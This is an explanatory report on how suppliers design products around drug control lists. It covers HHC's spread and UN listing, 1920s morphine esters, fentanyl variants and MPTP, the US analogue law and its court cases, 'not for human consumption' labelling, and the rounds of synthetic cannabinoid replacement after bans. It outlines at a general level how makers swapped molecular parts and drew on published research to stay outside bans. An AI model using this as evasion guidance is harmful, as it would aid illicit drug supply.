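# Designing Around Control Lists: New Drugs, Other Controlled Chemicals and AI Models

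## What is a control list, and how does a seller stay outside it?

A control list, or schedule, is the part of a law or treaty that names the items its restrictions apply to. The most familiar schedules are in drug laws, which forbid people to make, sell or possess the listed substances without permission. A product that the schedule does not cover is outside those restrictions, however closely it resembles one that is covered. Chemical-weapons treaties and anti-doping rules also have control lists, and some recent laws on artificial intelligence have numerical thresholds that serve a similar purpose.

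Makers can design around the list by changing a product enough to take it outside the control while keeping the effect that buyers want. The result is a variant. The fullest record of variants comes from the trade in new psychoactive substances. *New Psychoactive Substances* (Boneva, Bates and Akhgar, 2026) uses the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) definition, which covers drugs of abuse that the UN drug conventions of 1961 and 1971 do not control but that may threaten public health. "New" refers to their legal position and their arrival on the market, not their chemistry. Chemists first described HHC (hexahydrocannabinol), one of the most successful, in 1940, some eighty years before shops began to sell it.

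By the end of 2023, laboratories around the world had identified about 1,200 new psychoactive substances, and the UN had placed 78 under international control since 2015, according to *EU Drug Market* (2024) by Europol and the EU's drug-monitoring agency, EMCDDA (renamed EUDA in 2024). The lists cover more of the trade than this ratio, about one in fifteen, suggests, because most of the 1,200 never sold in quantity or soon disappeared. EUDA was monitoring 1,050 substances in Europe at the end of 2025, according to its *European Drug Report 2026* (2026), but authorities seized only about 400 of them in 2024, and five made up almost 90% of the quantity. A short list can therefore cover most of the trade at a given time if it names the right substances, but those can change within a few years. HHC was one of the five in 2024, and nobody had reported it in Europe three years earlier.

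### Who can change a list

The UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs, which has 53 member states, is at the top of the system. It votes on additions to the schedules of the 1961 and 1971 conventions, acting on advice from the World Health Organization (WHO). WHO's Expert Committee on Drug Dependence reviews the evidence on a substance's pharmacology, toxicity, potential for dependence and medical use. The committee reviews one substance at a time. It has reviewed about 450 since it first met in 1949, according to CND Blog's *The forty-eighth Expert Committee on Drug Dependence (ECDD)* (2025), and its October 2025 meeting took up four, including the coca leaf. In March 2026 the Commission listed the other three, a synthetic cannabinoid and two opioids. Such a vote obliges countries to apply control measures to the substance (WHO, 2026), but police and courts still work under national law.

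The European Union has its own three-step process for controlling new drugs. An early warning system collects reports from national laboratories, EUDA's scientific committee assesses the risks, and the European Commission proposes controls that member states must put into effect. The committee assessed three synthetic cathinones, stimulants related to the active ingredient of the khat plant, in 2025, and the Commission adopted controls on them in January 2026. Member states also take a common position in UN votes, and the Council of the EU's *Council Decision on the position to be taken* covers the March 2025 session.

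National governments need not wait for either body. In Britain, the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs (ACMD) advises ministers, who can then change the schedules to the Misuse of Drugs Act 1971. ACMD's *Covering letter to Dame Diana Johnson* (2025), the policing minister, accompanied a report on HHC and related compounds and cited growing detections in vapes, sweets and e-liquid cartridges. Several EU countries had moved to control HHC more than a year before that letter. As a result, the same gummy can be illegal in one country and sold in shops in a neighbouring one.

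### Four ways to draw the boundary

The simplest method is item listing, which controls things one at a time by name, as Schedule II of the 1971 convention does with hexahydrocannabinol. Its great merit is certainty, because a laboratory can identify the substance, a prosecutor can point to the entry, and a chemist in a legitimate firm can tell in advance whether a project needs a licence. Its weakness is that an entry covers only the substance it names, so a different compound falls outside it.

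A class-wide ban, or generic control, replaces the name with a written description, usually of a chemical core and a stated range of changes to it. It covers any compound that fits the description, including compounds that nobody has made yet. China introduced a generic control for synthetic cannabinoids in July 2021, and the Netherlands introduced one for synthetic cathinones in July 2025. The Dutch control is "all-encompassing", as EUDA calls it, only within the cathinone family, so a stimulant with a different core falls outside it.

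An analogue law covers unlisted drugs by comparing them with listed ones. The US Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act of 1986 covers an unlisted drug if its structure and effect are substantially similar to those of a drug in the two strictest schedules, and if the seller intends it for human consumption. Officials don't have to foresee or describe the drug. But a jury decides whether the law covers it only after the sale, after hearing expert witnesses argue about how similar the two molecules are. The requirement of intent for human consumption also lets a seller try to avoid the law by disguising the drug's intended use, without changing the molecule.

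A law can ban substances by their effect, whatever their chemical structure. Britain's Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 makes it an offence to supply a substance for its psychoactive effect if it can alter a person's mental functioning or emotional state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. Parliament then had to exempt alcohol, nicotine, caffeine, food and medicines, so the Act's schedule in effect lists what people may sell. Changing the molecule does not help a seller, because a drug without the effect would have no buyers. But the prosecution must prove that the substance acts on the brain, which can be difficult when scientists know little about it.

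The further a control list moves from naming items towards defining them by their effects, the harder it is to redesign a product to fall outside it. But there are also more products that an honest chemist, a retailer or a judge cannot classify in advance. Listing items by name has survived despite its gaps, largely because criminal law places a high value on people knowing beforehand what is forbidden.

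### HHC, from first sale to replacement

In 2018 a change in US farm law legalised hemp, meaning cannabis with very little delta-9-THC, the plant's main intoxicant. Growers soon had a surplus of cannabidiol (CBD), which manufacturers could convert into intoxicating compounds. These products are semi-synthetic cannabinoids, chemically modified forms of substances found in the cannabis plant. According to EMCDDA's *Hexahydrocannabinol (HHC) and related substances* (2023), producers read federal law as permitting any cannabinoid from hemp if the finished product held no more than 0.3% delta-9-THC by dry weight. They began with delta-8-THC in 2019 and added HHC in about September 2021.

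In Europe, delta-8-THC, which the 1971 convention names, turned up only occasionally, while HHC, which had no entry, spread quickly. The EMCDDA thought the listing might explain the difference but called the reason unclear. It warned that laboratories probably missed some delta-8-THC and that countries under-reported it. Two substances are also too few to prove that listing made the difference.

Danish police made the first European find of HHC in or around May 2022, when they seized a tincture called "CBN night", marketed as a sleep aid. By December laboratories had identified HHC in 70% of EU member states. Retailers sold it openly as a "legal" replacement for cannabis, in vapes, sweets and low-THC cannabis flower sprayed or mixed with it. At that time nobody had studied its pharmacology or toxicology in humans. Cell and animal experiments suggested effects broadly like those of THC, and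 consumers reported similar effects online.

National governments reacted first. At the end of March 2023, most EU states did not control HHC. A year later at least 18 did, according to EUDA's *New psychoactive substances* (2024). EUDA's *New psychoactive substances* (2025) found controls in at least 22 of the 27 European countries that had reported the drug.

The UN was slower. HHC was on the agenda of the WHO committee's October 2024 meeting, according to WHO's *Expert Committee on Drug Dependence* page. On 12 March 2025 the Commission on Narcotic Drugs voted to add it to Schedule II, with 49 in favour, 36 needed and the United States abstaining, according to *HHC Added to Schedule II of the 1971 Convention on Psychotropic Substances*, a blog post by the law firm Harris Sliwoski. Governments were notified on 9 June. Under the 1971 convention a change takes effect 180 days after that notice,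 according to EUDA's *New Substances 2025* (2026), so the listing came into force on 6 December 2025. At the same session the Commission listed four nitazenes, which are potent synthetic opioids, and those decisions took effect as soon as governments received the notice of 9 June (UNODC, 2025).

It took 43 months to get from the Danish seizure to the UN control. About 29 of them passed before the WHO committee met, while the drug spread, countries collected data and the committee found room on its agenda. The formal procedure took the remaining 14 or so, with five months before the vote and nine between the vote and the day the listing took effect. HHC was the first semi-synthetic cannabinoid to come under international control, as UNODC's *CND decision on international control of hexahydrocannabinol (HHC) and carisoprodol* (2025) notes, and by then 56 countries and territories had reported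 it.

Other semi-synthetic cannabinoids were on sale long before that date. EUDA now describes two close relatives of HHC, HHC acetate and HHC-P (hexahydrocannabiphorol), as replacements for it. The entry for HHC does not name either of them. Laboratories had found 24 semi-synthetic cannabinoids on European markets by the end of 2024, and 40 by the end of 2025.

Substitutes for HHC were available before the UN listing took effect. EMCDDA had recorded both HHC acetate and HHC-P in Europe by March 2023, some 32 months earlier, when few countries had listed HHC themselves. Suppliers seem to have been widening their range, perhaps in anticipation of government action, more than responding to any particular ban. The figures don't show how much of HHC's trade has since moved to its relatives. EUDA's 2026 report runs to the end of 2025, so it covers less than four weeks of the UN control, and its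 seizure totals are for 2024. Neither HHC acetate nor HHC-P is among the five full reviews and two preliminary ones in WHO's *49th Expert Committee on Drug Dependence documents*, prepared for the meeting of 19 to 22 October 2026.

### Listing time and replacement cost

Whether a list of names can keep up depends largely on how long it takes to list an item and how much a supplier must spend to bring an acceptable substitute to buyers. The listing time runs from the first sale to a control that police can enforce. The replacement cost includes finding a candidate, obtaining ingredients, setting up production, and the risk that customers dislike the result. If the listing arrives before the supplier has earned that money back, the next variant is a bad investment, but if it arrives years later, the supplier can plan for it as an ordinary business expense.

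HHC's listing time was 43 months at the UN and under two years in the faster EU states. Its replacement cost is harder to pin down because drug makers don't publish their accounts. It was low enough for two relatives of HHC to reach the European market within about ten months of the first HHC seizure there, and for 16 more semi-synthetic cannabinoids to appear in 2025 alone. But it was probably not zero. In 2024 HHC still accounted for most of the semi-synthetic cannabinoids that authorities seized, at 3.2 tonnes, although two dozen relatives were in circulation. Suppliers apparently saw reasons to stay with HHC while they could. Seizures are an imperfect guide, because authorities have more reason to stop a drug that is listed in their own law. A change in production also suggests new investment. EUDA reports that producers once converted CBD from hemp, but now also make products such as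 HHC-P that seem to be fully synthetic.

A legislature can shorten the listing time by adopting faster procedures. It can also raise the replacement cost by banning a whole class, because the supplier then has to find a product outside that class instead of slightly changing the old one.

### Redesign, concealment and smuggling

Selling HHC from a vending machine in a country that had not listed it was an example of redesign. The seller had no need to hide the product, and advertised its likeness to cannabis. Police who tested it would have identified it but had no offence to charge under the drug schedule. The sale was not necessarily lawful, however. EMCDDA put "legal" in quotation marks when it described the marketing, and a sweet containing an unlisted cannabinoid may well break the rules on food, medicines or consumer safety.

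Concealment changes what an inspector sees but not the product's legal status. EUDA describes traffickers who chemically bind cocaine into other materials, such as plastics, and recover it at special sites in Europe. They can still be prosecuted if the cocaine is found. EUDA also describes tablets that look like the painkiller oxycodone but contain a nitazene. Smuggling is the movement of forbidden goods past a border or a prison wall, by speedboat, by drone or in a shipping container. It often involves concealment, and Boneva and colleagues describe people who soak letters and photographs in synthetic cannabinoids and post them to prisoners.

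A government needs better laboratories, scanners, informants and customs officers to fight concealment and smuggling, and a longer list doesn't help. Extra customs officers do little against redesign until the law they enforce changes.

A case can fall into more than one category. Some drug tests fail to detect newer synthetic cannabinoids, which Boneva and colleagues give as a reason these drugs appeal to prisoners and patients in treatment. A single change to a molecule can therefore take it off the list and let it pass the test. Differences between national laws can also mix the categories. A trader who buys an unlisted drug openly in one country and drives it into a neighbour that has listed it becomes a smuggler at the border. EMCDDA and Europol suspect that some old substances have returned to the market because sellers are exploiting such differences.

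Redesign also happens further up the supply chain. Governments control precursors, the chemicals used to make a drug, through separate lists, and makers of amphetamine and MDMA have turned to what EUDA calls designer precursors. These are close relatives of the listed chemicals, made to avoid the controls and usually without any legitimate use. The final drug is still illegal, and the redesign serves only to get its ingredients through customs.

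## Why were drugs labelled "not for human consumption"?

The US analogue law of 1986 covers only substances intended for human consumption, so American vendors marked their products "not for human consumption" and sold stimulants as "bath salts" and hallucinogens as "research chemicals". Congress wrote the law to stop drug makers from redesigning drugs to avoid controls, which they had done since at least the 1920s.

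### Morphine esters in the 1920s

The Geneva opium convention of 1925 named morphine and heroin, two of the drugs that factories made from opium. Heroin is one of a family of morphine derivatives called esters, and some European manufacturers began to produce others, chiefly benzoylmorphine. UNODC's *Esters of Morphine* (1953), a history based largely on League of Nations records, describes these other esters as equivalent to heroin and without any medical advantage.

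The Hague convention of 1912 had tried to control new drugs in advance by covering any new morphine derivative that "generally recognized" research showed to be similarly open to abuse and similarly harmful. But the treaty didn't say who would decide when research was generally recognised, so governments could ignore the clause. The 1925 convention instead had a procedure for adding drugs. The League's Health Committee had to consult medical experts in Paris and send a recommendation to the League's Council, and the new control then bound only the governments that accepted it. The process took at least a year and a half.

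In 1928 the chairman of the League's opium committee said it was well known that manufacturers moved to a new narcotic whenever a convention covered the old one. That year traders sent six tonnes of benzoylmorphine to the port of Dairen (now Dalian), bound for China. Officials seized 1,350 kg, and the rest disappeared into the illicit market. The League's opium board estimated that about 12 tonnes of morphine reached illicit buyers as esters in 1929, though it warned that the figure might not be accurate.

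Production returns also support this. German firms converted 18.6 tonnes of morphine into drugs outside the convention in 1929, although about six tonnes would have met the medical demand for codeine and the other medicines in that category. Once the German government imposed controls, the figure fell to 9.1 tonnes in 1930 and 4.1 in 1931. Swiss conversion fell by almost two thirds in a year.

Manufacturers abandoned the morphine esters when their own governments controlled them, five years after the earlier convention. The 1931 convention then listed "other esters of morphine" as a class, according to UNODC (1950), so class-wide bans began soon after the problem appeared. Its negotiators had an advantage over later governments because the suppliers were registered companies whose governments could count their output.

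### "China White" and MPTP

In the last week of December 1979, two people with a history of heroin use died in Orange County, California. They appeared to have overdosed, but laboratories found no drug in their bodies. Fifteen people had died this way by the end of 1980. They had bought a powder called "China White", which chemists eventually identified as a variant of fentanyl, a painkiller used in surgery. Standard opiate tests could not detect it. It was also legal, because it was not on the US schedules.

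Henderson (1988), in *Designer Drugs*, tracked the trade through samples sent to his laboratory at the University of California. White (2014), in *Designer Drugs, China White, and the Story of MPTP*, credits him with coining the phrase "designer drugs". The government listed the first fentanyl variant on 22 September 1981, almost 21 months after the first deaths, and by then a second, legal variant was being sold. A third, which differed from the listed drug by one small group of atoms, was also legal. A much more potent variant arrived in the spring of 1984. Henderson's laboratory identified one fentanyl overdose every two months in 1983 and one a week in 1984. By 1987 it had found at least ten variants and 110 deaths, nearly all of them in California.

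An abstract held by NCJRS, the US justice department's reference service, attributes the variants to the rule that the government had to specify the exact structure of each substance it controlled. That rule explains why the variants were legal but only partly explains why chemists kept changing them. The first replacement was already on sale when the first listing took effect, much as HHC's relatives were. Around San Diego, dealers sold ordinary fentanyl, which was a controlled medicine. The drugs' potency and the failure of standard tests to detect them also gave makers reasons to stay with this family. The supply shrank sharply in 1985, a year before Congress passed the analogue law, so the law cannot have caused that drop.

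Nobody had tested these variants on people before selling them, and a separate group of drug users in northern California became severely ill after taking an untested drug. In July 1982, doctors in San Jose admitted a man in his early forties who was awake but almost unable to move. Langston recalls in *The MPTP Story* that psychiatrists and neurologists on his staff each thought the patient belonged to the other department. The man's symptoms were those of advanced Parkinson's disease, but they had appeared overnight. Langston's team soon found six more patients like him, and all seven had recently used a new "synthetic heroin".

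The makers had apparently intended to produce MPPP, a variant of the painkiller meperidine. Chemists had first made MPPP in 1947, but nobody had sold it as a medicine and the law did not control it. The batch that Langston's team obtained was almost pure MPTP, a by-product that destroys the same brain cells as Parkinson's disease. CDC's *Street-Drug Contaminant causing Parkinsonism* recorded outbreaks in California, Maryland and Vancouver over eight years, with two deaths in Vancouver. It warned that many more people had probably taken the contaminant and might fall ill years later.

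The poison came from a manufacturing error, which a careless chemist could also make with a listed drug. Langston does not show that the makers chose MPPP because it was unlisted. But a drug that no company has developed has no safety record, and users were the first to discover the contaminant in MPPP.

### What the 1986 law requires

The Senate Judiciary Committee reported in 1985 that the police were always a step behind chemists who slightly altered controlled drugs. Congress passed the analogue law in October 1986. In full, its three conditions for treating an unlisted drug as if it were in Schedule I, the strictest, are:

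- Its chemical structure is "substantially similar" to that of a drug in Schedule I or II.
- Its stimulant, depressant or hallucinogenic effect is substantially similar to, or greater than, that of such a drug. It is also enough if the seller claims or intends that it has such an effect.
- Somebody intends it for human consumption.

The Act does not define "substantially similar", and a drafting flaw puts "or" between the clause on structure and the clauses on effect, so that, read literally, either would be enough. In *United States v. Forbes*, Judge Babcock (1992) pointed out that this reading would make concentrated caffeine an analogue of a controlled stimulant, as it would powdered sugar if a dealer passed it off as cocaine. The House of Representatives had passed a version with "and" after the clause on structure, but the word was dropped from the final text without explanation. Babcock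 therefore required similar structure in every case. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the government accepted that reading, and the U.S. Supreme Court assumed it was right without deciding the point.

On this reading the Act does not cover a drug that acts like heroin but has an unrelated structure.

### Why the labels appeared

Structure and effect depend largely on the molecule, so a seller who wants to keep selling it can do little about them. Intent depends on the seller, who can easily create evidence of it with a label. Familiar labels such as "research chemical", "plant food" and "incense" all suggested uses that did not involve swallowing, smoking or injecting the product, though regular customers knew what they meant. "Incense", for example, was the common name for dried herbs sprayed with synthetic cannabinoids.

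Stephen McFadden supplied "bath salts", stimulant powders with effects like those of cocaine, to a video shop in Charlottesville, Virginia. In the McFadden case, the Supreme Court noted that his labels borrowed their language from the Act. Some carried the words "not for human consumption", and others stated that the product contained no analogues of a list of controlled drugs.

The connection is weaker for the other labels. British sellers of the stimulant mephedrone also called it plant food, although Britain had no law like the American one. They did so mainly to get around the rules on medicines. American sellers had a similar second motive, because federal law on medicines also depends on a product's intended use. The Act probably made such labels more common in the United States, but sellers would have had some reason to use them without it.

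### How prosecutors proved intent

On 21 July 2004 agents arrested ten people connected with five websites that sold hallucinogens and stimulants as research chemicals. In announcing this "Operation Web Tryp", the Drug Enforcement Administration attributed at least two deaths and 14 other overdoses to the products (DEA, 2004). One site purportedly sold landscaping supplies. The agency argued that the buyers were not scientists, quoting e-mail names from the customer lists such as "ecstasylight" and "psychedelic_stoner".

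Sellers' correspondence gave prosecutors better evidence. DEA's *U.S. Arrests Internet Merchants of Designer Drugs* (2004) describes the charges in New York, where one site took in about $568,000 in some 16 months. According to the complaint, an employee told the site's operator that he had joined an online discussion group under another name to find customers. She replied that she had learned from such groups which compounds to stock. When a customer described his experiences with a drug from the site, she asked a friendly question about them. When an undercover agent told her that his friends loved the product in nightclubs, she recommended another that was popular in European clubs. These were allegations at the time of arrest, but a disclaimer is of little use against such evidence. Wikipedia's article on *Operation Web Tryp* reports that one website owner was sentenced to 410 years.

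Congress wrote much of this reasoning into the law in 2018. The U.S. Code's *Treatment of controlled substance analogues* now has six factors that a court may consider:

- how the seller marketed and labelled the substance
- whether it is any use for the advertised purpose
- how its price compares with the normal price of what it claims to be
- whether somebody diverted it from legitimate trade or imported, made or distributed it secretly
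- whether the defendant knew or should have known that people would inhale, inject or swallow it
- whether somebody made or sold it in order to avoid the drug laws

The price test would have been a problem for the shop in Charlottesville, which bought McFadden's powder at $15 a gram and resold it at $30 to $70, far more than bath salts sell for. The amendment also provides that the absence of marketing or labelling for human consumption is not enough, by itself, to show that the seller did not intend people to consume the product. A defendant can still offer the label as evidence, but needs other evidence to support it.

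### Forbes and McFadden

Early defendants argued that the Act was unconstitutionally vague, and most lost. Judge Johnson (1990), in *United States v. Natalie Granberry*, affirmed the conviction of a woman who had arranged by telephone to sell ten tablets of an unlisted amphetamine variant for $100. The court found the Act's definition clear enough to give notice of what it prohibited.

*Forbes* was a harder case for the government. The defendants had allegedly distributed AET, an antidepressant that the drug company Upjohn marketed in 1960 and later withdrew because of side effects. Anyone could still buy it from two chemical manufacturers. Prosecutors called it an analogue of the hallucinogens DMT and DET. At the hearing, one DEA chemist testified that the structures were substantially similar because all three compounds share a structural core. Another DEA chemist disagreed because the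 molecules differ in the part that contains an amine group. The first chemist conceded that reputable scientists did not agree on a method for judging similarity. The same prosecutors' office had declined the case in 1990 because of this disagreement, but brought charges over the same alleged conduct in 1992.

Babcock dismissed the charges. He held that the Act was unconstitutionally vague as applied to AET, since a reasonable person would have had to guess whether it covered the drug and officials could prosecute arbitrarily. The ruling did not strike down the Act, and it depended on unusual facts. The defendants had not designed anything, and AET was a quarter of a century older than the law. Later courts mostly distinguished the ruling or declined to follow it. In *United States v. Klecker* (2002), a case over a hallucinogen known as "Foxy", the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District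 of Virginia cited a series of decisions that had rejected the vagueness argument. Chief Judge Wilkins upheld Klecker's conviction on appeal.

*McFadden* concerned what a seller must know to be guilty. The jury convicted McFadden on all nine counts after the trial judge told it, in effect, that he must have intended people to consume a substance with drug-like effects. The appeals court held that the Act required no other mental element. But in June 2015 the Supreme Court held that prosecutors must also prove that the defendant knew he was dealing with a controlled substance. They can do this by showing that he knew the drug was controlled under the federal schedules or the analogue law, even if he didn't know which drug it was, or by showing that he knew the features that make it an analogue, even if he had never heard of the Act.

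The Court rejected the government's broader proposal, which required only that the seller knew the product was illegal under some law. It also rejected McFadden's proposal that the seller must always have known the drug's structure and effect. It sent the case back for the appeals court to decide whether the faulty instruction had affected the verdict.

Chief Justice Roberts agreed with the result but doubted that knowing a drug's identity should always be enough. Most people who know that they have hydrocodone or dextromethorphan, both used in cough remedies, could not say which of the two the law controls. (It is hydrocodone.)

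The decision also changes how a label can affect a trial. Prosecutors may prove knowledge indirectly, for example by showing that the seller hid his activities, avoided the police or knew that the product gave a high like that of a controlled drug. A label that names controlled substances and denies that the packet contains their analogues suggests that the seller has read the Act, so it could help prosecutors prove knowledge even though it may help his defence on intent.

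### Is the analogue law a good answer to redesign?

In 2004 the DEA argued that the Act let police keep ahead of dealers' innovations, because prosecutors no longer had to wait for a drug to be listed. The government also argued in *Forbes* that juries routinely decide disputed facts, including similarity.

Defence lawyers answer that people must be able to know the law before they act. The *Memorandum of Amicus Curiae* from NACDL, the American association of criminal defence lawyers, argued that the Act gave ordinary people no fair notice that two synthetic cannabinoids, UR-144 and XLR-11, were prohibited, and left the government free to enforce it arbitrarily. Lawyers were still making this argument more than thirty years after *Forbes*, when the *Galecki Cert. Petition* (2024) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the Act is void for vagueness as applied to XLR-11.

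*McFadden* weakened the defence argument in one respect. Babcock had counted it against the Act that a defendant did not need to know the drug was similar to a controlled one. The Supreme Court has since required knowledge, and said that this eases concerns about vagueness. The requirement protects a seller who had no idea what he was selling, but it is less help to one who knows exactly what the molecule is and has found two experts who disagree about it.

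Prosecutions under the analogue law are also burdensome for the government. In each contested case, it has to win the expert argument over the molecule and then prove the seller's intent and knowledge. A guilty verdict does not put the drug on the schedules, so the next defendant can dispute the same molecule before another jury. Listing the drug ends that argument, and Congress has since placed fentanyl variants in Schedule I as a class. The analogue law therefore works best as a stopgap before a drug is listed, against sellers whose own messages show what they were doing.

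### How vendors label and sell now

Deligianni et al. (2026), in *Crawling Into the Unknown*, note that "designer drugs" and "research chemicals" are still common names for new psychoactive substances. In Germany, CORRECTIV's *Research Chemicals* (2026) describes online shops where customers can order such drugs in a few clicks, and where a new compound goes on sale soon after the last one is banned. In Spain, Pazos and Pubill Sánchez (2025), in *New drugs*, describe a similar trade, with hundreds of products delivered to the door.

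These shops seem to pay attention to the list. On 1 December 2025, Germany extended its law on new psychoactive substances to more nitazenes, to members of another family of potent opioids called orphines, and to one of the most discussed drugs in online forums, a relative of the painkiller tramadol. mindzone (2026), a German drug-information project, reported in January that the relevant online shops hardly offered these substances any more. The report came only weeks after the change and does not show whether the drugs moved to other channels.

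Where the law depends on a list of controlled drugs and not on intent, sellers don't need to label their products "not for human consumption". EUDA warns that edibles containing semi-synthetic cannabinoids look so much like ordinary sweets that children may eat them by accident.

In the United States the disclaimer has spread to peptides, short chains of amino acids that people inject to lose weight, tan or repair tissue. Most of those on sale are unapproved medicines, and the law at issue is usually the one on medicines, not the analogue law, but the argument over the label is the same. In August 2026 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent warning letters to five online sellers, according to Mondaq's *Federal Regulators And State Boards Crack Down On RUO Peptides* (2026). The products were labelled "not for veterinary or human use", but the sellers' websites offered injection instructions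 and dose calculators. The FDA concluded from the websites that the products were for people. Ohio's pharmacy board had gone further in December 2025. It advised that clinics may not lawfully possess medications labelled for research only, even if the patient consents, so for clinics the label is itself the evidence of a violation.

TRM Labs, which traces cryptocurrency payments, has been tracking more than 200 companies that sold ingredients for fentanyl, and at least 50 of them now sell peptides, according to Hindustan Times' *Chinese Makers of Fentanyl Ingredients Now Sell Bootleg Peptides to Americans*. Closing vendors' websites, the main result of the 2004 operation apart from the arrests, may achieve less now than it did then. In *The Storefront Loophole*, Latham (2026) found that three wholesale marketplaces registered in the United States still carried advertisements from five Chinese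 chemical companies, although the US government had sanctioned or indicted such sellers or seized their websites.

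## What replaced each banned synthetic cannabinoid?

Synthetic cannabinoids are laboratory-made drugs that act on the same receptors in the brain as THC. Most have chemical structures very different from those of the compounds in the cannabis plant, unlike HHC and the other semi-synthetic cannabinoids. Synthetic cannabinoids accounted for about a quarter of the new psychoactive substances under monitoring in Europe in 2024, according to EMCDDA and Europol. Governments have been banning them since 2009, mostly one at a time, so there is a long record of what sellers do after a ban.

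### From JWH-018 to ADB-BUTINACA

"Spice", a brand of dried herbs for smoking, appeared in Europe in about 2004 as a legal alternative to cannabis. In late 2008 chemists found JWH-018 and another synthetic cannabinoid in it, according to EMCDDA's *Synthetic cannabinoids in Europe* (2021). Germany added both to its narcotics law in January 2009. The UN did not list JWH-018 until 2015.

Germany gained little from acting quickly. *"Spice"-related deaths in and around Munich, Germany* reports that at least eight more compounds of similar structure appeared on the country's drug market within three years of the first discovery. Laboratories across Europe reported one new synthetic cannabinoid in 2008 and 31 in 2012.

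The early replacements were close relatives of JWH-018, such as AM-2201. XLR-11 and UR-144 followed, and the UN listed them in 2017 and 2018. A large group came next and grew to dominate the market. It included compounds with names beginning AB- or ADB-, and 5F-MDMB-PINACA, which many laboratories call 5F-ADB.

China made most of the bulk powder that reached Europe, and it often banned a compound before the UN did. The dates below for China's bans come from *Legislating novel psychoactive substances*, a study of drug deaths in Britain.

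| Compound | Control in China | Control by the UN |
|---|---|---|
| AM-2201 | 2015 | 2015 |
| AB-PINACA, AB-CHMINACA | 2015 | 2018 |
| AB-FUBINACA | 2015 | 2020 |
| 5F-MDMB-PINACA | 2018 | 2018 |
| ADB-FUBINACA, AMB-FUBINACA | 2018 | 2019 |
| 5F-MDMB-PICA, 4F-MDMB-BINACA | 2021 | 2020 |
| MDMB-4en-PINACA | 2021 | WHO advised it in 2020 |

The switches after 2018 are the best documented. In 2019, after China had banned 5F-MDMB-PINACA, the German market moved to 5F-MDMB-PICA and 4F-MDMB-BINACA. The UN listed those two in 2020, and seizures of MDMB-4en-PINACA rose that year, according to *New Psychoactive Substances Intoxications and Fatalities during the COVID-19 Epidemic*. MDMB-4en-PINACA had been on the market since 2017, so the listing seems to have moved sales to a compound that suppliers already had, although the review concludes that a new variant appears as soon as a government controls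 the old one. By 2021, MDMB-4en-PINACA and ADB-BUTINACA were among the dominant compounds in Europe.

### Where makers found the next compound

Most synthetic cannabinoids have a core, a tail, a linker and a linked group. EMCDDA builds the names from codes for these parts. In MDMB-4en-PINACA, "MDMB" stands for the linked group, "4en-P" for the tail, "INA" for the core and "CA" for the linker. 5F-MDMB-PINACA differs only in the tail.

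Makers usually kept most of the molecule and changed one or two parts. After Germany listed a compound, the replacement commonly had a slightly different tail or linked group. These small changes added up over several rounds. The AB- and ADB- compounds had a linked group resembling an amino acid, and many also had a new core. Later makers tried more unusual cores and tails, partly in response to laws that covered whole families of compounds. They had many options because, as EMCDDA notes, a wide range of molecules can activate the cannabinoid receptors.

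They also had little need to invent new compounds. Academic researchers had made large numbers of them while looking for painkillers, according to *Structure-activity relationship of prevalent synthetic cannabinoid metabolites on hCB1*. The JWH compounds carry the initials of John W. Huffman, a chemist at Clemson University, and the AM compounds came from the laboratory of Alexandros Makriyannis. Drug companies made others, including AMB-FUBINACA and ADB-FUBINACA, which Pfizer first made in 2009 as painkiller candidates, according to *The Blurred Lines Between New Psychoactive Substances and Potential Chemical Weapons*. Patents cover the families that later became common on the drug market.

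These publications made it cheaper to replace a banned compound, because a supplier could read how strongly a candidate acted on the receptor before paying anyone to make it.

### China's class-wide ban

China announced in May 2021 that it would control synthetic cannabinoids as a class, and the ban took effect in July. It covers compounds built on any of seven general cores, according to *Study of the Metabolic Profiles of “Indazole-3-Carboxamide” and “Isatin Acyl Hydrazone” (OXIZID)*. A small change to the tail therefore no longer took a compound outside Chinese law.

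The ban disrupted the supply of nearly all known synthetic cannabinoids to Europe, as EUDA reported in 2025, and MDMB-4en-PINACA and ADB-BUTINACA became much harder to obtain. Makers responded with compounds with other cores. The best known are the OXIZIDs, which appeared in the United States, China and Singapore but never became widespread in Europe. The DEA included one OXIZID among eleven increasingly common compounds it considered potentially hazardous, according to *Behavioral pharmacology of novel synthetic indazole, indole, and benzimidazole cannabinoids in rodents*.

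Why they failed there is unclear. Fifteen new synthetic cannabinoids were reported in Europe in 2021 and 22 in 2022, compared with about ten a year before. EMCDDA and Europol think makers may have developed them to avoid the Chinese ban. Laboratory studies found that some were active, but others may have been useless as drugs or may only have been ingredients for making them. In 2023 the number of new compounds fell to five, the lowest in 14 years. New compounds appeared fastest while the supply was shrinking, so the number of variants is a poor guide to how much of the drug is on sale.

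EU seizures of synthetic cannabinoid powder also fell, from 503 kg in 2022 to 10 kg in 2023, but four Dutch customs seizures of a single compound, JWH-210, made up 457 kg of the 2022 total. China had banned JWH-210 by name in 2015, so the class-wide ban did not change its legal status there, and nobody knows where the powder came from. Without those four seizures, the total fell from about 46 kg to 10 kg, still a drop of more than three quarters.

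A 2017 review, *Novel Psychoactive Substances*, predicted that controlling whole classes would most likely end the replacement of banned cannabinoids. At the end of 2023, this looked largely right for powders from China.

### Production in Europe

Police dismantled five synthetic cannabinoid sites in the EU between 2017 and 2021, all of which were mixing or packaging imported powder. In 2023 they found two where workers may have been synthesising the drugs. One was in Greece, where an investigation that followed Lithuania's seizure of eight parcels led police to a warehouse and a makeshift laboratory with 41.5 kg of powder. The group running it took orders through an encrypted messaging service and posted the drugs to customers in five EU countries, the United States and Australia. The other was in Barcelona, where police seized precursors, laboratory equipment and more than 7.5 million doses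 of new psychoactive substances.

In 2023, authorities also seized 148 kg of a precursor that can be used to make several synthetic cannabinoids, including MDMB-4en-PINACA. In 2024, the Netherlands seized over 107 kg of MDMB-4en-PINACA powder and 130 litres of liquid. EU countries seized 159 kg of synthetic cannabinoid powder that year, 16 times the 2023 total, and the Dutch powder made up about two thirds of it. EUDA interprets all this as a sign that manufacture has shifted to Europe, close to the customers. The Dutch seizures are weaker evidence of this than the two laboratories, because the powder may have come from elsewhere.

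If EUDA is right, this is more displacement to another country than redesign. The makers went back to a compound that customers already knew, even though it was controlled. A class-wide ban may encourage this, since selling a new variant within the class carries no less legal risk than selling the old one. EMCDDA and Europol also report that few of the precursors are controlled.

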